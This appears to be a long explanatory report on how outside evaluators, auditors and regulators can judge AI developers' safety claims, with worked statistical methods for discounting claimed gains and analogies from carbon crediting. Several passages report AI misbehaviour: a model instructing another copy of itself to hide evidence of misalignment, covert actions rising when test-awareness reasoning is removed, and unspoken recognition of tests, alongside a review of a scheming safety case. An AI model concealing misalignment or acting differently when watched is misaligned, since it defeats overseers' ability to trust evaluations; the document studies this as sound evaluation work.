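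The bank could ask the fraud developer whether anyone had trained the assistant on prompts from the pool or rewordings of them, how many versions had taken the test, and whether any internal result contradicted the 75%. It should ask for written answers from a named person, preferably as part of the contract, because the developer would then have more to lose by answering falsely.

A developer can also be honest but wrong. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the classifiers it uses to filter misuse. If an evaluator had asked in the tenth month whether the classifiers were working, the company might sincerely have said yes.

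Outside evaluators can be reassured when a developer discloses unflattering information. OpenAI told METR about incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch and report more dangerous behaviour. METR also said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer such faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

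### Listing the doubts that would defeat a claim

An evaluator without access can still examine a developer's reasoning, especially if the developer publishes a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Reviewers go through it step by step and write down every defeater, which is a doubt that would invalidate a step if it proved correct.

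*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. Six reviewers worked on it for about a day a week over three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

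DeepMind argues that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It also argues, based on its own tests, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, so the reviewers looked for reasons to doubt either claim.

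The team members first read the paper separately and noted their concerns, so that no one's first impression would influence the others. Two members then each took one branch of the argument, questioned every step in it and criticised the other's findings. They attached each defeater to the step it threatened. The team also made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, to check whether DeepMind had missed any.

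Some of the doubts were about definitions. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The paper covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether "the model" included the tools and memory connected to it.

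The reviewers' most important objection was to DeepMind's claim that the model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause such harm, and that the AI would be under similar oversight. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of argument. They gave two counter-examples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million.

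Knight Capital's losses were below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both cases were also accidents, so they don't show that a scheming AI could make a harmful change without its supervisors noticing. But the CrowdStrike case contradicts the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. An AI that could make sabotage look like an ordinary mistake might need much less stealth than DeepMind assumed. If so, even a flawless test showing that Gemini lacks the stealth of top humans would not establish that it is safe.

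The reviewers also questioned how long the argument would remain valid. The safety case relies on models lacking certain abilities, including situational awareness, which developers are working to improve because it makes models more useful. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case specify which observations would invalidate it.

The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous. DeepMind might be able to answer some of the doubts with unpublished documents. For example, the reviewers found no analysis of hazards and safety requirements, but couldn't tell whether DeepMind had never done one or had not published it.

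The bank can do the same on a smaller scale:

| Step in the fraud developer's argument | Doubt that would defeat it | What could settle the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Violations fell from 8% to 2% in the test | The developer left out runs that went badly | Complete logs of every run |
| The test resembles the fraud that the bank faces | The bank's scammers use other methods | The bank's own fraud records |
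| Refusing a request stops a scam | Scammers rephrase the request until it works | A test with repeated tries |
| The bank will receive the version that took the test | The developer has since changed the assistant | A term in the contract, and a new test after every update |

The bank can investigate its own scammers, and the effect of repeated attempts, without learning any of the developer's secrets. It needs the developer to provide the logs and the contract. If the developer refuses either, the bank at least knows which steps of the argument remain unsupported.

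### Auditors who can see confidential evidence

Publishing everything would remove many of these doubts, but it would also expose trade secrets, private data and details that attackers could use. Other industries avoid this by letting an independent auditor see confidential records and publish a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Auditors would verify the companies' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with relevant standards.

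Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company. A model can cause harm before its release, through internal use or theft, and safety also depends on how the company makes decisions. Auditors would review training processes and governance records, and interview staff. Because AI systems change constantly, auditors should list the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as expired when those assumptions no longer hold.

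The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. Level 2 is the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. No audit available now can therefore rule this out.

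Many contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from more auditing. But some safety claims can't be tested without deep access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives an example from a study of scheming that Apollo ran with OpenAI. When the researchers removed the parts of o3's written reasoning that mentioned being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read the answers can't do this experiment.

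Access to the written reasoning may not be enough either, because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes recognised tests without saying so. Apollo Research puts the rate of this unspoken recognition at 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated recognition. Apollo proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

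### What outside assessors depend on

Companies often decide what outside assessors may publish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it had let METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. Anthropic requested no redactions. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR made no changes to its conclusions. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

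METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot project that METR began in February 2026 and in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each participant could leave without any announcement until it had approved the release of its confidential information. A reader therefore can't tell whether some other company withdrew after seeing a bad result. Companies could also redact their confidential information, and METR mentioned the redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

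METR says openly how much it needs good relationships with these companies. It admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it pushed back only on redactions it considered important. It stands by its conclusions but says the project was not designed to provide robust accountability.

Refusing payment removes only part of this dependence. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments but does accept access and free use of models, and it couldn't do much of its work without them. Commercial auditors usually take a fee from the company they assess. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contract terms, so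 that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and an urgent search for other ways to pay for audits.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there are also few qualified assessors. The work combines several kinds of expertise. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while professional auditors know how to examine internal controls and evidence, and that neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's work. She runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in high entry requirements. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of company accounts in the United States.

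### The Illinois law and the White House accord

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, they must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with it. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that auditors must have suitable expertise and no financial conflicts of interest. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

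The public will see only redacted summaries of the audits. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general will receive the full versions, but Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes their versions as summarised and redacted too.

A compliance audit can show that a company follows its own framework, but not that the framework makes its systems safe. The law partly addresses this by requiring the framework to describe how independent third parties evaluate catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. This requirement would be of little help to the bank, because ordinary fraud would almost never qualify as a catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes such a risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50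 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Before the law passed, the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without established national standards or certification. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Lawmakers later clarified the auditors' qualifications and postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. It is unclear whether enough good auditors will exist by then.

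The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Six AI companies signed it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They committed to technical and operational controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to develop standards together in regular meetings.

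Outside review was still optional at Anthropic shortly before the accord. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

By early November, Desai was criticising the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. A firm might even assess controls it had helped to design. If a developer advertises its fraud assistant as "independently assessed", the bank should find out who did the assessment, who paid for it, which safeguards the assessors examined and what they left out.

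## Calculating how much of a claimed gain to credit

The developer's test of the fraud assistant showed a gain of 75%, but its prompts shared templates, so the true gain on such prompts could plausibly be between 44% and 89%. The evaluator expects about 70% of the gain to persist in real use, but this transfer factor could be as low as 50% or as high as 90%. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the assistant needs a single figure, the credited gain.

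Some regulators and funders reduce every claimed gain by a fixed percentage. An evaluator who knows how weak the evidence is can instead calculate a discount based on that weakness, using one or more of five methods.

### The lower end of an interval

The simplest method is to credit the lowest gain that is still plausible given the test results:

credited gain = measured gain − z × standard error.

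The number z sets the degree of caution. If the gain comes from a risk ratio, the evaluator does the same calculation on the logarithmic scale:

credited gain = 1 − risk ratio × e^(z × standard error).

The fraud developer's risk ratio is 0.25, and the standard error of its logarithm is 0.41 after allowing for the shared templates. The credited gain is the lower end of the 95% interval (z = 1.96), which is 1 − 0.25 × exp(1.96 × 0.41) ≈ 1 − 0.25 × 2.23 ≈ 44%.

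If evaluators always used this value of z and the tests had no other faults, they would credit too much in about 2.5% of cases. With z = 1.28, they would credit too much in 10% of cases, and the fraud developer would get 58%. With z = 2.33, those figures would be 1% and 35%. Because the credit depends so much on z, the evaluator should choose z before seeing the results.

This method suits tests whose main weakness is a small number of prompts. It does not correct for bias. If a developer tests on prompts its training team has seen, the measured gain will be inflated, and running a million of those prompts will only produce a very narrow interval around the inflated figure.

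### Shrinkage towards similar interventions

An unusually good result from a small test probably owes something to luck. An evaluator who knows what similar interventions achieved can move the estimate towards that record, which statisticians call shrinkage. If the record has a mean and a standard deviation, and errors are roughly normal, the formula is

credited gain = past mean + w × (measured gain − past mean),

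where w = (past standard deviation)² / [(past standard deviation)² + (standard error)²].

Suppose similar interventions reduced violations by 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a test of a new one shows a 60% reduction, with a standard error of 20 points. The weight on the new test is w = 225 / (225 + 400) = 0.36, so the credited gain is 30 + 0.36 × 30 ≈ 41%. The weight is below half because the test's standard error is larger than the standard deviation of past effects. If the standard error were 5 points, w would be 0.9 and the credited gain 57%.

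Shrinkage is useful when a developer announces the best of many variants and can't retest it. It produces a best estimate, here 41%, and the true gain is about as likely to be below that as above it. An evaluator who also wants a margin for error can use the lower end of the 95% interval. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 12 points, so the lower end is 41 − 1.96 × 12 ≈ 17%.

A fair record is hard to find. If developers publish only their successes, a past mean of 30% is too high. If the new intervention works differently from the old ones, their results may be a poor guide to its effect. The fraud evaluator has no usable record, because developers measure their gains with different prompts, judges and numbers of tries.

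### A factor for each known bias

When the evaluator knows why a measured gain is misleading, they can correct for each reason separately:

credited gain = measured gain × f₁ × f₂ × …

Suppose a misuse filter stops 80% of harmful requests in a test. A tenth of harmful requests reach the model through an older interface with no filter, so the first factor is 0.9. A quarter of the people the filter blocks rephrase their request and get the same help, so the second factor is 0.75. The credited gain is 80% × 0.9 × 0.75 = 54%.

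Some corrections increase the claimed gain. In an earlier example, a judge's false alarms made a true gain of 75% look like 57%, so the correction is to multiply the measured gain by about 1.3. An evaluator who corrects only the biases that favour the developer will underestimate the gain.

This method works best if each factor comes from its own evidence and the factors do not overlap. Overlap is easy to miss. For example, a transfer factor derived by comparing test results with real conversations already includes any loss that occurs because the model recognises tests. Applying a separate factor for evaluation awareness would count that loss twice.

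### Conservative Bayesian inference

Some harms are so serious that a test result is acceptable only if it shows none. The evaluator then has to infer how high the harm rate could still be, given that the test found no harm. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior that states how probable each possible rate was before the test, and nobody can honestly supply that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that the evaluator can justify, and computes the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

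Engineers developed the method for software such as the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which an assessor wants to know whether the software's probability of failing each time it has to act is at most 1 in 10,000. Before testing, the assessor is 75% confident that this probability is no higher than 1 in 100,000, the developers' stricter goal, and has no other beliefs about it.

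Infinitely many priors are consistent with this one statement. The worst of them leaves the assessor least confident that the software meets the limit after a clean test record. It places the whole 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest rate the statement allows for it, because a clean record would count more in the software's favour if the rate were lower. It places the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, because software with that rate breaks the limit but passes tests more often than any worse software would.

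With the worst prior fixed, Bayes' rule gives the confidence after n independent tests without a failure:

confidence = 0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ].

After 20,000 clean tests this is about 95%. Every other prior that fits the assessor's belief would give at least as much confidence.

The same calculation can show how much of a gain to credit. Suppose a language model used to give dangerous help in response to 1 in 1,000 requests. If an evaluator with the same starting belief sees about 20,500 clean tests after an intervention, they can say with at least 95% confidence that the rate is now at most 1 in 10,000, and credit a gain of 90%. The number of tests needed depends heavily on the starting belief. If the evaluator had been only 50% confident that the developer had met the stricter goal, they would need about 32,700 clean tests.

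These figures assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao also let the assessor doubt this. The table shows the worst-case confidence for an assessor who is sure the tests are independent, and for one who sees a 1% chance that the outcomes are positively linked, so that one success makes the next more likely. In the worst case, the link is so strong that software that passes the first test passes them all.

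| Clean tests | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 1% chance of linked tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 94% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 200,000 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |

With the small doubt included, a long clean record eventually lowers confidence. Even software that meets the goal of 1 in 100,000 has only a 13% chance of passing 200,000 independent tests without a failure. So long a flawless record starts to suggest that the tests can't reveal failures, perhaps because they are too easy or because the checker misses errors. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) concludes that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic.

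The decline does not occur if the assessor can justify some confidence that the software has no faults, since perfect software would produce a flawless record of any length. Such confidence may be reasonable for a very simple reactor shutdown system, but hardly for a language model. Test outcomes are also linked if a model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, so the doubt is serious for AI.

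Caution of this kind requires much more testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands without failing. If the assessor uses a full prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free tests are enough. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst case within each range, the requirement rises to 46,861 tests, about ten times as many.

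They also warn that the method's answer is conservative only for the specific question asked. The worst prior for a claim about the failure rate differs from the worst prior for a claim about the next 46 demands, so an evaluator can't use a cautious answer to one as a cautious answer to the other. And if the evaluator can justify probabilities for only two ranges, a single observed failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, however many tests went well. The method therefore doesn't suit the fraud assistant, which produced 20 violations. It suits rare and serious harms, where tests find no failures and the evaluator has some evidence from outside the tests.

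### No credit until a stated test is passed

An evaluator can also credit none of the claimed gain until the intervention passes a test, and then credit a fixed amount, with both the test and the amount announced in advance. For example, the evaluator might credit a filter with a 50% gain if the 95% interval for its measured gain lies entirely above 50% when attackers get ten tries per prompt and use prompts that are new to the developer. If the measured gain is 65% with an interval from 45% to 80%, the evaluator credits nothing.

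Safety engineers use a related approach called safety integrity levels, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Engineers first assess the risk, which determines the target level and so how much the risk must fall. They work out how to achieve that reduction only after the target is set. Feakins and colleagues think similar standards could help with frontier AI, although safety engineers have long had reservations about such levels. Developers' own capability thresholds are a possible starting point, but no industry standard yet specifies how much a safeguard must reduce the risk at each level.

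This method suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bank will receive the version of the assistant that was tested. It also suits interventions whose gain can't be measured, such as an incident-reporting procedure that has to pass a drill. But it gives a good intervention that narrowly fails the same credit as a useless one. This would happen often with small tests, since Kaur's calculation showed that they fail to detect most interventions that cut a harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

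### The credited gain for the fraud assistant

For the fraud assistant, the evaluator can combine the test interval with the transfer factor.

The earlier figure of 53% for real use (75% × 0.7) is slightly too high as an average, because the true risk ratio could be further above the estimate of 0.25 than below it. Averaged over its uncertainty, the ratio is about 0.27, so the average gain in the test is 73%. The best estimate of the gain in real use is therefore 0.73 × 0.7 ≈ 51%.

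A cautious evaluator might then take the lower end of both ranges and credit 0.44 × 0.5 = 22% of the claimed gain. But the gain would be this low only if the test's overstatement and the transfer factor were both near their worst plausible values, or if one were even worse. If the two errors are unrelated, they are much less likely to occur together than either is alone.

The alternative is to combine the uncertainties first and take a lower end once. The test gain has a standard deviation of about 0.12. If the range from 0.5 to 0.9 is a 95% interval, the transfer factor has a standard deviation of about 0.10. The variance of their product is

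0.73² × 0.10² + 0.70² × 0.12² + 0.10² × 0.12² ≈ 0.0125,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.11. With a normal approximation, the lower end is 0.51 − 1.96 × 0.11 ≈ 29%. (The distribution is slightly lopsided, and a calculation without the approximation gives about 28%.)

| Calculation | Credited gain |
|---|---|
| Developer's claim | 75% |
| Best estimate for real use | 51% |
| Lower end of the test interval, with no allowance for real use | 44% |
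| Both uncertainties combined, then one lower end | 29% |
| Both lower ends multiplied | 22% |

The evaluator credits a 29% reduction. If real scammers used to get usable help in 5% of their conversations, the evaluator would assume that the rate has fallen to about 3.6%, rather than the 1.25% implied by the developer's claim.

The discount is 46 percentage points. About 24 of these are for losses the evaluator expects, mainly because the intervention will have less effect in real use. The other 22 are a margin for uncertainty, which the developer can shrink. If the developer repeated the test with 1,000 unrelated prompts per version and found the same violation rates, the credited gain would rise to about 35%.

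This calculation applies when the evaluator has judged the transfer factor separately. If they derived it from simulated conversations with both versions, they should use the gain in the simulation directly instead of multiplying. In the example in the section on checking the behaviour, that gain was 53%, with an interval from 38% to 64% for chance errors, so the credit would start at 38%, before any allowance for errors in the simulation. The bank can't do this because the developer deleted the old version.

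### How separate cautious steps compound

The difference between 22% and 29% comes entirely from being cautious twice. An evaluator who credits the lower end of a 95% interval intends to accept a 2.5% chance of crediting too much. Multiplying two lower ends reduces that chance to about 1%, which the evaluator did not intend.

Using a cautious value for each factor separately makes the final estimate more cautious than intended, and the excess grows with each added factor. Suppose an evaluator applies four independent factors, each with a best estimate of 0.9 and a lower end of 0.8. Multiplying the best estimates leaves 66% of the measured gain, and multiplying the lower ends leaves 41%. Combining the four uncertainties first and then taking one lower end leaves 52%. With k independent and equally uncertain factors, using the lower end of each makes the margin √k times as wide as intended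 on a logarithmic scale, so with four factors it is twice as wide.

This can easily go unnoticed if different people do each step. A testing team might report the lower end of its interval, a deployment team apply a pessimistic transfer factor, and a release committee take off another ten points to be safe. The fraud developer would be left with 12%, and nobody could say how much confidence that figure represents. It is better for each team to pass on a best estimate with its uncertainty, and for the committee to decide once how cautious to be.

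Multiplying the lower ends is reasonable if the errors have a common cause. Suppose the same judge scored both the test and the evidence used to estimate the transfer factor, and it misses violations that come with a warning. If this inflated the measured gains in the test and in real use by 31 percentage points each, the true figures would be 44% and 22%, and the transfer factor would be 0.5. The evaluator who credits 29% is assuming the errors are unrelated, and should be able to explain why.

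### When two safeguards fail together

Assuming that safeguards fail independently can also lead an evaluator to credit them with far too much. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter, and claims that each stops 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both. But if the filter stops only half of the attacks that get past the refusals, 5% get past both.

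The developer's claims are compatible with both results, and with more extreme ones. In every row of this table, each safeguard would stop 900 of 1,000 attacks on its own:

| What the filter does | Attacks that get past the refusals | Of these, stopped by the filter | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stops everything that the refusals miss | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| It fails independently of the refusals | 100 | 90 | 10 |
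| It stops half of what the refusals miss | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| It stops nothing that the refusals miss | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Two safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks can together let through anywhere from none to 10% of them. If they failed independently, 1% would get through, but there are reasons to expect more. A developer may train the model and the filter on the same examples, so that a request in a rare language fools both. Attackers also reuse methods that work, so over time the attacks that get past the model's refusals will tend to come from people who are good at disguising their requests, which makes those attacks more likely to get past the filter too.

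The evaluator should therefore measure the filter on the attacks that the refusals missed:

share that succeeds = (share that gets past the refusals) × (share of those that also gets past the filter).

This takes more work than testing each safeguard separately, because the evaluator needs about 1,000 attacks to find 100 that get past the refusals. If the filter stops 50 of those, the 95% interval for its success rate on them is about 40% to 60%. That is imprecise, but it rules out the 90% expected if the two safeguards failed independently. When such a test is impossible, the cautious choice is to credit only the better of the two safeguards, which here means 90% instead of 99%.

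### Putting numbers on confidence in a safety case

The credited gain of 29% also depends on assumptions that no interval accounts for, such as the assumption that the developer reported every run. Some researchers want to assign a probability to each step of a safety case, including such assumptions, and combine these probabilities to estimate how likely the main claim is to be true.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on part of an argument about cyberattacks, using Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases. The claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This required monitoring to detect the attack within a day, staff to update the safety case within five days, and the model to be offline a day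 later. Each step needed evidence and a reason to consider that evidence relevant. With the assumption that the steps follow each other without delay, the argument had seven components.

They combined the probabilities in two ways. The product method multiplies them, which is correct if the components are independent. The other method adds up the doubts:

confidence ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about each component).

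Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the second formula holds even when the components are dependent. This makes it the natural choice for an evaluator who suspects a common cause of failure, such as one overworked team doing both the monitoring and the updates.

The researchers gave the seven components illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%, which multiplied to about 17%. The other method adds up the doubts, which came to 150%, so it could guarantee only 0% confidence in the claim. To reach 95% confidence under either method, each component would need a probability of about 99.3%. The claim was a small part of a full safety case, and the researchers thought such certainty would be extremely difficult to achieve for any component.

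Critics of quantified confidence consider the numbers unreliable. Graydon and Holloway's review of earlier methods, which Barrett and colleagues discuss, found that proponents usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them, and that some methods could give implausible results. In another study, 13 of 19 practitioners interviewed about how they gain confidence in safety cases had a negative view of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that a single number could capture the qualitative information in a piece of evidence. But no more than two of the 19 named any one of the leading quantitative methods as a way to gain confidence, so they may have had little experience with them.

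A more basic problem with the arithmetic is that every new step with any doubt attached lowers the total, so a developer who spells out ten assumptions scores lower than one who leaves five of them unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result upwards for a more thorough argument, but such adjustments are subjective.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to avoid the worst of Graydon and Holloway's criticisms. They apply numbers only to arguments that reviewers have already judged sound, and their calculations are conservative. They concede that the absolute values mean little, and recommend using them for comparisons, such as finding the part of an argument that most needs work.

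In the cyberattack example, Barrett and colleagues considered two doubts, that attacks might go undetected for weeks and that managers under pressure might keep the model online. With their invented probabilities, disproving the first would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, and disproving the second would raise it only to 20%. The developer would therefore gain more by investigating the monitoring, and this ranking could be right even if all the probabilities were somewhat too high or too low. They also argue that a developer of a less dangerous system can use numbers to judge when it has done enough safety work.

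One proposal is to use language models in place of experts in a Delphi process, a structured way of collecting and combining expert estimates, so that the starting probabilities depend less on one person's opinion. Other people could then reproduce the estimates, which would make the process more transparent. The estimates could still be wrong, especially if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

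Opponents also object to the extra effort. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that each of three methods would take between 13 and 26 hours to apply to an argument with about 350 elements. This seems modest next to the four person-months that reviewers spent on DeepMind's safety case. But Diemert and Weber did not time anyone using the methods. They assumed that judging a piece of evidence takes five minutes on average. If it took an hour, their shortest estimate would rise from 13 hours to over 130. That estimate is for Certus, which is their own method.

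Recent attempts to do this for AI safety cases have mostly not produced a number. In their 2026 review of DeepMind's argument about scheming, Barrett and colleagues asked how much more probable the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They answered with five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, rather than point estimates, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. More precise arithmetic also could not settle the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether their results carried over to deployment. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The two reviewers who did this work found that it forced them to examine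 the evidence properly, although the outputs were not directly useful.

Bloomfield was a member of that team, so even a co-inventor of the method saw no point in a total for this case. This fits his rule that numbers come after soundness, since the reviewers still had unanswered doubts about the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a company called RobotCorp, whose example safety case was still too immature for a confidence assessment under Assurance 2.0. Feakins and colleagues suspect that many quantitative methods from traditional safety engineering will not work well for systems as unpredictable as frontier AI.

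The critics have the better case on absolute figures. Nobody has shown that safety cases with a calculated confidence of 95% are right 95% of the time, and there are too few cases for frontier AI to check. The ranking of doubts is more useful because it can stay the same even when the probabilities are moderately wrong.

Evaluators should keep doubts about the argument separate from the credited gain, as the fraud assistant example shows. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer left out bad runs and that the training achieved nothing. The best estimate falls only from 51% to 46%, but the lower end falls from 29% to zero, because the 10% chance of no gain exceeds the 2.5% chance of over-crediting that the method allows. Testing more prompts would not resolve this doubt. The bank would do better to give no credit until the developer hands over complete logs of every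 run, then credit 29% if the logs confirm the result.

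## Discount rules in carbon crediting, medicine, charity and nuclear safety

The evaluator who credited the fraud assistant with a 29% reduction had little precedent for choices such as accepting a 2.5% chance of crediting too much and setting the transfer factor at 0.7. People in older fields have faced similar choices for decades. Carbon standards credit forest projects for trees that would otherwise have disappeared, drug regulators approve some medicines without a placebo comparison, charity funders pay for benefits that appear years later, and nuclear regulators license software that must almost never fail.

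### Carbon credits: a deduction for sampling error

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide (or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas) that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Projects usually estimate how many tonnes they have avoided or removed from samples, so the estimate contains random error. Verra, which sets rules for such projects and issues their credits, deducts more when the error is larger.

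Under Verra's *VCS Methodology Requirements*, a project calculates a 90% confidence interval for its reduction and expresses half the interval's width as a percentage of the estimate. If this percentage, U, is 10% or less, there need be no deduction. Otherwise the formula is

deduction = U × 0.4307 / 1.6449.

Dividing by 1.6449 converts U into a standard error, and 0.4307 is the number of standard errors that Verra subtracts. This is the lower-end method from the previous section with z = 0.43, so it leaves a one-in-three chance that random error has led to too many credits. In Verra's example, a project's estimated reduction is 100,000 tonnes, with a standard error of 20,000. U is 32.9%, the deduction is 8.6%, and the project receives 91,400 credits.

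| Half-width of the 90% interval (U) | Deduction | Credits for an estimated 100,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 100,000 |
| 32.9% | 8.6% | 91,400 |
| 100% | 26% | 73,800 |
| Over 100% | Everything | 0 |

With the same z, the fraud assistant would get 0.51 − 0.43 × 0.11 ≈ 46% instead of 29%. Verra's mild deduction is reasonable for a buyer of credits from many projects. Some projects' estimates are too high by chance and others too low, so even a small deduction from each should leave the total below the true reduction. A bank that buys one fraud assistant can't rely on this averaging.

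### Why the deduction did not stop over-crediting

Errors that all favour the seller do not cancel out across projects the way random errors do. Verra tells the people who write its crediting methods to reduce systematic error as far as practical, but the formula deducts only for random error.

In projects that aim to prevent deforestation, known as REDD projects, the baseline is the amount of forest that would have disappeared without the project. Nobody can observe this, so projects using the older methods estimated it from "reference areas", other forests meant to show what would have happened. The methods included guidelines for choosing these areas, but according to Calyx Global's *5 Insights shaping carbon credit quality and price*, projects still manipulated the selection in their favour.

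Suppose a project protects 50,000 hectares of forest and bases its estimates on a reference area that loses 2% of its forest a year. The baseline is then a loss of 1,000 hectares a year. If the project loses 200, it claims to have saved 800. But if the protected forest faced less danger and would have lost only 0.5% a year without the project, the true baseline is 250 hectares and the project saved 50, one-sixteenth of what it claimed.

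If satellites measure the lost area to within a few per cent, U is below 10% and no deduction applies. Even the maximum deduction of 26% would leave the project with credit for about 590 hectares. Better images would narrow the uncertainty interval, but the estimate would still be wrong. An AI developer can make the same mistake by testing on prompts chosen because the old version failed on them.

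According to Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026), journalists and peer-reviewed research both found in 2023 that REDD projects had received far too many credits. Calyx Global sells ratings of carbon credits, so it profits from doubts about their quality, but its own analysis matched the academic findings.

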